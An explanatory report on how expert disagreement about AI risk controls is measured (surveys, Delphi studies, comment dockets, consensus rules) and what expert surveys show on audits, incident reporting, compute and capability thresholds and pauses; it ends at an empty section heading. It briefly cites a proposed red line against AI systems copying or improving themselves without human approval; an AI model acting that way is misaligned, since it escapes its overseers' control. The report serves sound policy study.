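# Expert disagreement about AI risk controls: how it is measured and what it implies for policy

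## How expert disagreement is measured

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rely on specialists, who often give conflicting advice about the same measure, such as rules on computing power. Training a large AI model takes a great many specialised chips, so a government could supervise AI development partly by supervising the chips. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 19 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and others in mid-2024 whether the EU should regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI, rather than only how people use the finished systems. Eleven agreed (58%), four were neutral and four disagreed. An official deciding whether to write such a rule could read that as a majority in favour or as a failure to agree. The researchers described "relative agreement" in their text but recorded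 no consensus in their table, because 58% fell just short of their lowest cut-off, 60%. If one neutral panelist had agreed instead, the table would have shown a low level of consensus.

A risk control is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to reduce harm from AI. Examples include regulating chips, outside audits of AI companies, a duty to report incidents, risk assessments before release, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Much of the argument concerns general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), and especially frontier models, the most capable ones at any time.

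Many of these controls are new, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work, and officials cannot always wait for more. Other fields have the same problem. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formally consulting experts as one of the only options when policy must be made before there is conclusive evidence.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest way to measure expert disagreement is a survey. Researchers write a list of statements, choose an answer scale, send the questionnaire to people they regard as experts, and count the replies. Each person answers once, alone. Surveys are cheap and can reach many people, but whether the results describe experts in general depends on who replies. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) reports on 54 respondents chosen for their expertise rather than at random. Of these,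 91% were based in Europe or North America, and the researchers warn that people already worried about disinformation may have been more likely to take part. They add that the survey measures perceptions, not observed effects. The same is true of any study of expert opinion, so a panel's agreement that an audit would help is not a test of the audit.

Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their field, often in the form of probabilities. Researchers choose a quantity that has a definite answer, even if nobody knows it yet. They recruit people who know the subject, test the questions, and ask each expert to spread probability over the possible answers. They then report the individual answers or combine them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization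 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had each expert divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. If one expert puts 10 points on "catastrophic" and another puts 40, they differ by 30 percentage points. If they had been asked only whether catastrophe is "unlikely", both might have said yes, and the difference would not have been recorded.

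In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation*, Morgan treats words alone as inadequate for expressing uncertainty, which is a reason to ask experts for numbers. But Morgan also discusses overconfidence, and distinguishes topics where experts have a basis for informed prediction from topics where nobody does. Predictions about untried AI rules may well belong to the second group. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method, so two careful teams could run an elicitation differently and neither could show that its way was better.

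In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and panelists may revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and one another's anonymous comments, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague or a majority, and repeated rounds let panelists correct answers based on a misread definition.

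In the textbook version, the rounds continue until the answers settle. In practice, according to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), organisers seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice, and they often ask for a single figure without having panelists defend extreme estimates in writing. A Delphi study can show which disagreements survive an exchange of arguments, if one took place, but it cannot show that the panel's final answer is correct. Some panelists may also move towards the middle simply because the others are there. Delphi studies overlap with expert elicitation. *We’re only in it for the knowledge* counts the Delphi method among the first formal kinds of elicitation, and Saeri and colleagues collected their probabilities within a Delphi study.

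A Policy Delphi is designed instead to bring out disagreement. Turoff (1975), in *The Policy Delphi*, argued that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees", so the organisers should draw out the strongest opposing views they can. In six phases, the group states the issue, lists the options, records first positions, looks for the reasons behind the disagreements, judges those reasons, and goes back to the options. Turoff thought this would take five rounds in principle, though most organisers try to manage with three or four. Panelists rate each option's desirability and feasibility separately. They can answer "no judgment" but cannot give a neutral rating, because a neutral answer adds little to a debate. The exercise can end in disagreement without having failed. Turoff describes panels that began in agreement and finished in disagreement, once people noticed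 that the issue was harder than they had thought.

The chip question at the start comes from a Policy Delphi that differs considerably from this design. Ojanen and colleagues used two rounds, kept a neutral midpoint, and gave the panel only general findings from the first round. They also let new people join in the second round, where only 12 of the 19 respondents had answered before. They had invited 203 people. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The researchers defend the open panel as a way to collect more perspectives. That is reasonable, and the written comments are useful for that purpose, but the percentages are a weak guide to what European experts as a whole believe.

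Governments have their own instrument, the comment docket, which is the public file of written submissions an official body receives when it asks for views on a rule or question. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the US process. An agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasoning and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. Anyone may comment on any part of the proposal. The agency may extend the period, hold hearings or open a second period for replies to earlier comments. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with its response to the major criticisms. It must base its decision on the whole record, including comments, data and expert opinion, and cannot decide by counting the comments for and against.

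Companies, campaigners and academics who submit arguments to a docket do so on the public record, knowing that a real decision may follow. People who answer researchers' anonymous questionnaires do neither. But a docket is not a representative sample of expert opinion, because people choose whether to write in, and those with something to gain or lose have the most reason to do so. If an official receives ninety letters against a rule and ten in favour, those counts don't show how experts divide.

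### Scales, averages and consensus rules

Most surveys and Delphi studies turn opinions into numbers. A common scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly agree), though some researchers number the same five answers from 1 to 5. Standard summaries include the mean (the sum of the ratings divided by the number of raters), the median (the middle rating when they are sorted in order) and the share agreeing (the percentage of raters who chose +1 or +2). The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance of the ratings from the mean.

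In an invented example, twenty experts rate two risk controls, an outside audit and a limit on computing power. All twenty give the audit +1. Fifteen give the computing limit +2 and five give it −2. Both controls average +1, so reporting only the average would hide the disagreement about the computing limit.

| | Outside audit | Computing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1 | +1 |
| Median | +1 | +2 |
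| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.7 |
| Share agreeing | 100% | 75% |
| Share within one point of the median | 100% | 75% |
| Largest share in two adjoining categories | 100% | 75% |

The two controls have the same mean rating, but every expert mildly favours the audit, while the computing limit has fifteen strong supporters and five strong opponents. The standard deviation reflects this difference. For the computing limit, fifteen ratings lie 1 point from the mean and five lie 3 points from it, so the average squared distance is (15 × 1 + 5 × 9) / 20 = 3, and the square root of 3 is about 1.7. (Dividing by 19 instead of 20, as statisticians do when a panel represents a larger group, gives 1.8.) The largest possible value on this scale is 2, reached when half the panel is at each end.

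Researchers need a consensus rule, a cut-off fixed in advance, to say whether a panel agrees. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% to lie exactly on it. Ojanen and colleagues took the two adjoining categories with the most answers, and called the consensus high if they held more than 80% of the panel, medium above 70% and low above 60%. The audit passes under either rule. The computing limit has a median of +2, and 75% of its ratings are +1 or +2, the only ratings within one point of that median. This is a medium consensus under Ojanen and colleagues' rule, but no consensus under Saeri and colleagues' rule, which requires 90%.

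Under the looser rule, the two adjoining categories can include the neutral one, so "consensus" need not mean that people lean the same way. When Ojanen and colleagues asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models within a few years, 41% of the panel said this was unlikely and 41% chose the neutral answer, which the researchers recorded as a high consensus. Requiring more than 60% of the panel to choose the median answer guards against this, since a panel split evenly between two answers cannot meet that threshold.

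A standard deviation also can't show whether experts have split into camps, because it measures only how far their answers spread. If ten experts choose +1 and ten choose −1, there are two camps and the standard deviation is 1. If the twenty spread evenly over all five answers, there are no camps, but the standard deviation is higher, about 1.4. The difference matters to officials because two camps suggest a dispute between opposing positions, while an even spread may only mean that people are guessing. Turoff therefore told organisers to mark which items had polarised answers and which had evenly spread ones. Printing the full distribution shows the difference better than any single figure.

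Using the standard deviation to measure disagreement also means assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of security projects from 1 to 5. They then replaced those ratings with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. In their hypothetical panel of ten, seven people choose 4 and three choose 5. The standard deviation of these ratings is 0.48 on the original scale, a modest disagreement, but 43.5 on the new scale, larger than the mean of 37. The researchers returned to the original scale to report disagreement. On that scale, the standard deviations for 68 real projects ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89, so the value of 1.7 for the invented computing limit would be a very deep split by that workshop's standards.

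### Facts, values and words

None of these figures shows why people disagree, and the reason matters a lot for policy. On the chip question, two panelists might disagree about a fact, such as whether AI models will soon need so little computing power that controlling chips achieves nothing. They might agree on the facts but differ in their values, because one would accept slower innovation for a small reduction in risk and the other would not. Or they might read the question differently, since "proactively regulate" could mean anything from a reporting duty to a licence, and the question bundles infrastructure, computing power and chips together. Turoff warned against compound statements for this reason, and found that votes on policy items were very sensitive to wording.

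Better evidence can in principle settle a dispute about facts, but not one about values, which needs a political decision or a compromise. A dispute about words may disappear once someone rewords the question.

Saeri and colleagues try to sort their own results into empirical and normative disagreement. They call disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks "largely empirical", because exposure is a matter of fact, and disagreement about who is responsible for dealing with the risks "largely normative", because it depends on how one assigns blame along a chain of companies. This sorting is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and the ratings don't establish it. The same caution applies to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which experts rated the safety of AI answers about mental health. Disagreement, measured by the mean absolute deviation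 (the average distance from a central rating), was greatest for answers that touched on suicide, at 0.598 points, against 0.461 for attention deficit disorder. The researchers think the experts probably differed in how much clinical risk they would tolerate and in how directive they wanted an AI system to be. If so, more data on the answers would not reduce the disagreement.

Differences in how experts interpret a question's wording are easy to overlook because they look like any other spread in the answers. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts said that misread questions could have affected the results, and they had different ideas of what counts as a "policy action". They also wanted an "I don't know" option, because they could only tick "very low confidence". Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem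 when they asked how much harm AI would do if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to prevent it. They deliberately kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a number, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

Turoff wanted the organisers of a Policy Delphi to find out whether differences of judgement came from missing information or from self-interest. Much of the argument about AI risk controls is about the same question. One view is that experts disagree mainly because they are uncertain about the facts, above all how large the risks are and how well the controls would work. Another is that the disagreement reflects experts' interests and commitments, such as an employer's business or a position they have long defended in public. A third is that officials need not settle the cause before acting, and should write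 rules they can revise as evidence arrives.

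## Risk controls that most surveyed experts support

Experts who disagree about regulating chips may still agree on many other controls. In two surveys, from 2023 and 2024, specialists in AI and its risks responded to long lists of named risk controls. Large majorities in both surveys supported outside audits, risk assessments before release and incident reporting, and legislators have since written versions of these into law. But respondents give up nothing by ticking "agree", so some of this support may be weaker than the percentages suggest.

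### Fifty practices and 27 measures

Schuett and colleagues (2023) ran the first survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents read 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and rated each from −2 to +2 or answered "I don't know". The survey defined AGI labs as companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs. Some statements were optional and received 36 to 39 answers each.

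On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each statement, and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had the support of all but one of the 51 respondents (98%). Five of these had the highest average ratings: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, safety restrictions on the use of a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. The other two were monitoring models in use and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. Seventeen of the 50 practices would pass the strict consensus rule that Saeri and colleagues used in their Delphi study.

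The practice that drew the most disagreement was avoiding jumps in capability, which means not releasing a model much more capable than any that exists. Six of the 37 people who rated it disagreed (16.2%), and 57% agreed. Letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release drew 15.4% disagreement. Notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model was the only practice without majority support. 42% agreed with it and only 13% disagreed, while 29% were neutral and 16% didn't know. In the whole survey, 103 of 2,285 ratings were disagreements.

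Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks covered by the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. They approached 303 specialists in AI safety or in one of those four areas, and 76 replied. Respondents could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible, explain their ratings in writing, and pick the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

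Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that incident reporting together with security information sharing would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessment before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release. The table compares the two surveys on seven controls covered by both, and adds two that only Uuk and colleagues asked about. The figures are the percentages who agreed somewhat or strongly.

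| Control | Labs should do it (2023) | Would reduce risk to critical sectors (2024) | To democracy (2024) | From CBRN threats (2024) | From bias (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 96 | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Risk assessment before release | 98 | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Outside audit before release | 98 | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Release in stages | 92 | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 94 | 57 | 41 | 64 | 58 |
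| Identity checks on customers | 87 | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 |
| Registering large training runs | 78 | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 |
| Capability restrictions | not asked | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 |
| Unlearning | not asked | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 |

Wherever both surveys covered a control, more respondents thought that labs should adopt it than thought it would reduce any given risk. The gap is widest for registering large training runs with a government body. In 2023, 78% thought labs should do this, but in 2024 no more than 46% thought it would effectively reduce any one of the four risks. The panels and the wordings differ, and some respondents in 2024 may have answered "I don't know" about risks outside their field, so the comparison is only suggestive. The two views are also compatible, since someone who thinks a register would be cheap and might help a little can agree that labs should register their training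 runs. Average agreement across all the listed controls was 85% in the 2023 survey and about 61% in the 2024 survey.

In written comments on the second survey, many respondents compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation. Several wanted companies to report near misses as well as accidents, although one warned that regulators could receive more reports than they can handle. Respondents valued audits because an outsider may notice what a company overlooks. They considered measures that rely only on a company's internal processes, such as risk committees, less effective without independent oversight.

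Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, ranked at or near the bottom for every risk. Experts who commented on it called it immature. They doubted that anyone could cleanly remove something as diffuse as bias, and worried that the removed abilities might be recoverable. Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, also ranked low, at 37% to 51%. At most 9% of respondents marked any one measure as technically infeasible. The researchers conclude that at least 91% thought each measure feasible, but this slightly overstates the result because it counts everyone who left that option unticked, including people who said they didn't know.

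Support depended a good deal on the risk. Average support across the 27 measures was 70% for CBRN threats, 65% for critical sectors, 57% for bias and 52% for democratic processes. Capability restrictions, which limit what a model can do, had 75% support against CBRN threats and 33% against bias. A model probably has to be quite capable to help someone build a biological weapon, but even a crude one can treat job applicants unfairly. Support for advanced information security was 66% against CBRN threats and 36% against bias. Some respondents wrote that safety drills suit sudden emergencies and do little about slow harms. Support for outside audits fell less, but it was still 25 points lower for democratic processes than for CBRN threats. An official who hears that experts support a control should therefore ask which risk they meant.

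### Agreement that costs nothing

Part of the agreement comes from how the researchers chose what to ask about. Schuett and colleagues took their practices from what labs already did or planned to do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the literature and kept measures that seemed likely to help, using criteria such as whether experts had recommended them for similar risks. This approach produces a useful list, but one that experts are likely to approve of. In MIT's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a scan of 13 documents, testing and auditing was the most common kind of control, with 127 mentions, just ahead of risk management with 125. Experts who rate audits highly are therefore partly agreeing with their own field's literature. Still, they didn't approve of everything on the list, and they gave unlearning low ratings.

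The wording of the 2023 statements probably also increased support. One statement said labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, and another said they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who would keep a model off the internet and someone who would only exclude a few users can both strongly agree that labs should set appropriate restrictions. The statement against capability jumps has no such qualifier, and it drew the most disagreement. An exception is the statement about registering training runs with an "appropriate state actor", which got less support despite its qualifier. The researchers speculate that respondents weren't sure which state actor that would be. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement, which is too little time to work out how each measure would operate.

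Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argue that a survey can first establish which ideas have broad support, and others can then work out the details. That is a fair way to choose what to study next, but it is a weaker defence of their suggestion that regulators could use the findings to decide which specific provisions to include in a law. A provision on audits has to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens if the model fails, and respondents gave no opinion on these points. The researchers also did not ask for reasons, so two people who agreed about audits may have had quite different audits in mind.

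Uuk and colleagues went further and asked respondents to assume ideal conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator monitored them, so that the ratings would reflect the value of the measure itself and not doubts about enforcement. This separates two questions that people often confuse, but it also excludes many of the reasons an informed person might expect an audit to fail. Respondents raised some of those reasons in their comments, pointing out that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating models and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it. Several complained that the measures' effectiveness depended on significant "ifs". The researchers accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures.

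Neither team asked whether a control's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. An audit might delay a release by months and give outsiders access to trade secrets, so an expert could think audits effective but not worth these drawbacks. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a high percentage shows that experts think a measure could reduce a risk, but not necessarily that they want governments or companies to adopt it. They are less careful in their summary, where they conclude from the results that effective regulation should mandate reporting and independent oversight. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes weighing experts' estimates of a policy's cost against its expected effect and what members of the public want. However, the expected effect comes from simulations with a language model, which are a poor substitute for evidence from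 real audits.

Companies would bear much of the cost, but few people from industry answered the second survey. Industry made up 17.2% of the people Uuk and colleagues approached but only 7.9% (six people) of those who replied. The researchers say they may have missed practical objections, and that academics and non-profit staff may lean towards caution.

The shortage of industry respondents cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of the 2023 respondents (25 of 51) worked at AGI labs and they supported the practices too. Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed more than the others, with an average rating of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. That ordering is doubtful, because the ratings they list for each practice average 1.42 for the labs, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academia. Lab staff agreed less than academics with notifying a government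 before a release (0.55 against 1.45) and with pausing the development of dangerous models (1.36 against 1.91). With groups this small, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single practice.

AI labs do not necessarily adopt the risk controls that their employees endorse in a questionnaire. In the 2023 survey, 79% of respondents wanted labs to have a chief risk officer, 81% a board risk committee and 86% an internal audit team, yet the researchers found no public evidence that the labs had any of these. The labs may not have got round to it. The employees who answered may also have had little say in the matter, since the researchers had mostly looked for people with a record in safety and governance. Participants in a workshop that accompanied the survey suggested that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same. *Open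 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems of this kind, where implementation falls short "despite apparent consensus", from problems on which scientists have yet to agree.

### When experts have to choose

Surveys can test support for controls more strictly by limiting how many each respondent may choose. Uuk and colleagues asked experts for the best ten of the 27 measures, so random picks would have put each measure on about 37% of the lists. Outside audits appeared on 64%, incident reporting on 55%, whistleblower protections on 54% and risk assessment before release on 53%. No other measure reached half, and unlearning appeared on 9%. The three controls with the highest ratings stayed near the top when experts had to choose, which is better evidence of support than the ratings alone.

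Some other measures ranked differently in experts' top-ten lists than in their ratings. Between 68% and 76% of respondents thought that giving vetted researchers access to models would be effective, but only 36% put it in their top ten, about what would be expected by chance. Banning AI from high-stakes uses received middling ratings, but 46% put it in their top ten. The researchers suggest that experts may see such a ban as more effective when combined with other measures, but they add that the survey was complex and some of these differences may be due to inconsistent answers.

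The choices also differed by field. Twenty of the 29 AI safety experts chose incident reporting, but only three of the 13 experts on democratic processes did. Sixteen of the AI safety experts chose risk thresholds that would halt a model's development or release, compared with one of the democracy experts and about half of the experts in the other three fields. The democracy experts preferred risk assessment before release (ten of 13) and whistleblower protections (nine of 13). Nine of the 14 experts on bias chose advanced access for outside researchers, compared with ten of the 29 AI safety experts. These gaps could be due to chance, because the groups are small and there are 27 measures to compare. They would need to be tested in a larger survey before being treated as established differences.

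Both surveys are old for this field, but the contrast between rating and choosing has appeared again since. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the 54 respondents in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* separately rated five controls on disinformation: government regulation, digital watermarks, media literacy, enforcement by platforms and technical detection. A majority gave each control at least 5 out of 7 for effectiveness, ranging from 63% for detection to 74% for regulation.

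When the same people had to rank the five controls, the agreement largely disappeared. The average ranks ran from 2.98 to 3.28, close to the 3 that would result from no agreement. Government regulation got 30% of the votes for most effective control and 15% for least effective, while media literacy got 26% and 24%. The researchers had expected two camps, one favouring technical fixes and the other regulation, but did not find them. They conclude that these experts agree that the controls work but disagree about which should come first. The numbers fit that conclusion, although 5 out of 7 is only mild support, and these respondents also faced no consequences for their answers. None of the five controls is an outside audit or a duty to report incidents, so the survey supports the general pattern but does not show whether experts still rate those two as highly as they did in 2024.

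Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports a similar split among cybersecurity experts. They ranked legal and regulatory frameworks second among the obstacles to dealing with AI threats but disagreed about the remedy. Only about a quarter wanted federal requirements for all sectors.

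## Where agreement ends: thresholds, triggers and who decides

A law that requires outside audits or risk assessments has to specify which models it covers, when the duty begins and what happens if a model fails. Governments and companies often settle such questions with a threshold, a preset point beyond which someone must take further action. For example, a law might require an audit of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Experts who all support audits can still disagree about where to set the threshold, what it should measure and who should choose it.

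*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first expert survey on the subject, run with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly rich countries. Schuett also led the 2023 survey of practices at AGI labs. In September and October 2024 the team invited 379 people, about 70% of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on the same scale of −2 to +2 and could skip any of them. About 160 people rated the opening statements, but only about 113 rated the last ones. A separate public consultation asked six open questions and drew 45 participants.

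### Four kinds of threshold

A training compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

A capability threshold specifies something a model might be able to do and the safeguards that would make that ability acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the AI company Anthropic, under which the company needs stronger safeguards if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

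Schuett and colleagues use "red line" to mean a capability that is unacceptable no matter what safeguards are in place. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

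The easier a threshold is to measure, the less closely it tends to track the harm. A developer can count training operations, but many other things affect how dangerous a model is. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, but respondents to the survey agreed that nobody has reliable methods for estimating the risk (an average rating of 1.23). Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one made the same complaint, saying "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A test score is easy to check, but a harmless model could exceed the chosen score and a dangerous one could stay below it.

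Respondents to the 2024 survey supported having capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). They were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28).

### General principles and specific terms

The survey's respondents agreed strongly on general principles but much less on how to apply them. The table pairs some of these principles with one way each could be applied.

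| Principle | Average | Possible term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 | Auditors should do this, accredited or not | 0.46 |
| Thresholds should have an explicit justification | 1.42 | Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 | There should be two tiers, for unacceptable and for broadly acceptable risk | 0.02 |
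| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 | Exceeding one should not trigger a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
| Different thresholds should play different roles and use different metrics | 1.13 | Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 | Governments should set outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds | −0.03 |

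These are some of the least popular terms, and a few alternatives scored higher. Verification by accredited third parties scored 1.28, for example, so the low score for auditors "accredited or not" probably reflects doubts about unaccredited auditors, not about outside verification. But the general pattern holds across most of the survey, partly because the principles, such as the idea that a threshold needs justification, are hard to oppose.

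Some principles may also have won support because respondents read them differently. Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47). The questionnaire explained this as updating thresholds periodically, but Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the word can also mean setting a threshold that will survive technical change. The two meanings would require quite different laws.

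### Computing power as a trigger

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. In the public consultation, 19 participants valued them because training compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, so a regulator can identify powerful models before anyone builds or releases them. Twelve liked that the thresholds are numerical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for making compute the main threshold because it is a measurable input that frontier models need, while capability tests cannot cover every danger. It proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, partly by using capability tests.

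The most common objection in the consultation, from 25 participants, was that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen said that compute thresholds quickly go out of date. Some invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer can stay under a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer when it answers, either by reasoning at length or by producing many answers. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it.

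Schuett and colleagues list the role of compute thresholds first among the questions that divided their respondents, but their figures show more agreement than that suggests. Respondents agreed that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a model's risks are unacceptable (1.20). In the consultation, 26 participants wanted to combine compute with other thresholds, while three thought it sufficient alone and four strongly opposed using it. Using compute to pick out models for closer examination scored 0.68, well above the 0.28 for having compute thresholds at all, even though the first requires the second. Respondents may have been more comfortable with a compute threshold once they knew how limited its use would be, so specific terms can sometimes raise support as well as lower it.

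The statement that some thresholds should use training compute was the most disputed in the survey, but the dispute was fairly mild. Its standard deviation was 0.97, not much above the average of 0.89 for the security projects that experts rated at the workshop described earlier. Taken at face value, that standard deviation and the mean of 0.28 imply that at most about a quarter of respondents chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", so most had a moderate view or none.

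Respondents divided most clearly by sector. Those in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The private sector was also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These gaps are large, but the groups were probably small. The private-sector averages in this comparison all match multiples of 1/12 and the others all match multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the groups had only 12 and 33 people.

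In September 2026 Ansari described an emerging position in the literature that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but cannot be the whole regime. This is one author's reading, but it matches what most of the 2024 respondents thought. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether a threshold should count only the computing used in pre-training, the main and usually longest phase of training, or also the computing used to improve the model later and to run it. A threshold that counts only pre-training would miss the smaller model in Ansari's example.

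In the European Policy Delphi, support for regulating computing power varied with the wording of the question. Only 11 of the 19 panelists backed proactive regulation of chips and computing power. In the same round, Ojanen and colleagues asked how important it was for EU regulation to prioritise each of five stages of an AI system's life. Infrastructure and computing power had the highest average rating, and 14 of the 19 panelists (74%) called it important. At least three people therefore considered computing power an important target for regulation but did not agree that the EU should proactively regulate it. They may have doubted that such regulation would work, or reacted to the broad wording of the question.

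### After a model crosses the line

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rated two responses to a breach well above public disclosure, which scored 0.81. Pausing development and deployment after a model crosses a red line scored 1.27, and adding safeguards after it passes a capability threshold scored 1.23. Respondents also wanted closer scrutiny of any model that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). These ratings don't quite match the paper's summary, which says that experts wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but did not agree on what else companies should do.

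Agreement was weaker on when a company should have to stop. Four statements about pausing got quite different ratings:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| A company should pause if it passes a capability threshold and cannot provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Red lines should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |
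| A company should pause if its model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.83 makes sense, because the longer statement limits the pause to cases where the company has run out of alternatives. The two statements about red lines mean nearly the same thing, yet their averages differ by 0.34. Fewer people answered the later one (115, compared with about 138), and those who dropped out may have been more sceptical. Either way, a difference of a few tenths between two statements in this survey is weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

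The high score for pausing at a red line is also partly due to how the term was defined. If a red line is an unacceptable capability, it is hard to object to stopping there. People can still dispute which capabilities qualify and how to tell when a model has one. Field and colleagues asked about one case, AI that automates AI research, and defined a red line more loosely, as a limit that should trigger a big response. Their interviewees were split. One former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some interviewees doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

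Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI has automated a company's research. That fits the support for disclosure in the 2024 survey. However, only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and just 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed. Reporting also postpones the harder decision about what to do with the reports.

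Respondents to the 2024 survey were, on average, exactly neutral on the statement that breaching a risk threshold should not lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, "due to the unreliability of current risk estimation methods". The statement combines a claim about the methods with a recommendation. Respondents had agreed in a separate question that reliable methods are lacking, so their differences on the strict rule are probably not about the methods. When nobody can estimate a risk well, one person will prefer to block a model that might be safe and another to release one that might be unsafe, even with the same evidence.

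Even where respondents wanted companies to add safeguards, they agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). Most of these experts would approve of a law requiring "adequate" safeguards, but they could not yet tell a company how to comply with it.

### Who decides and who acts

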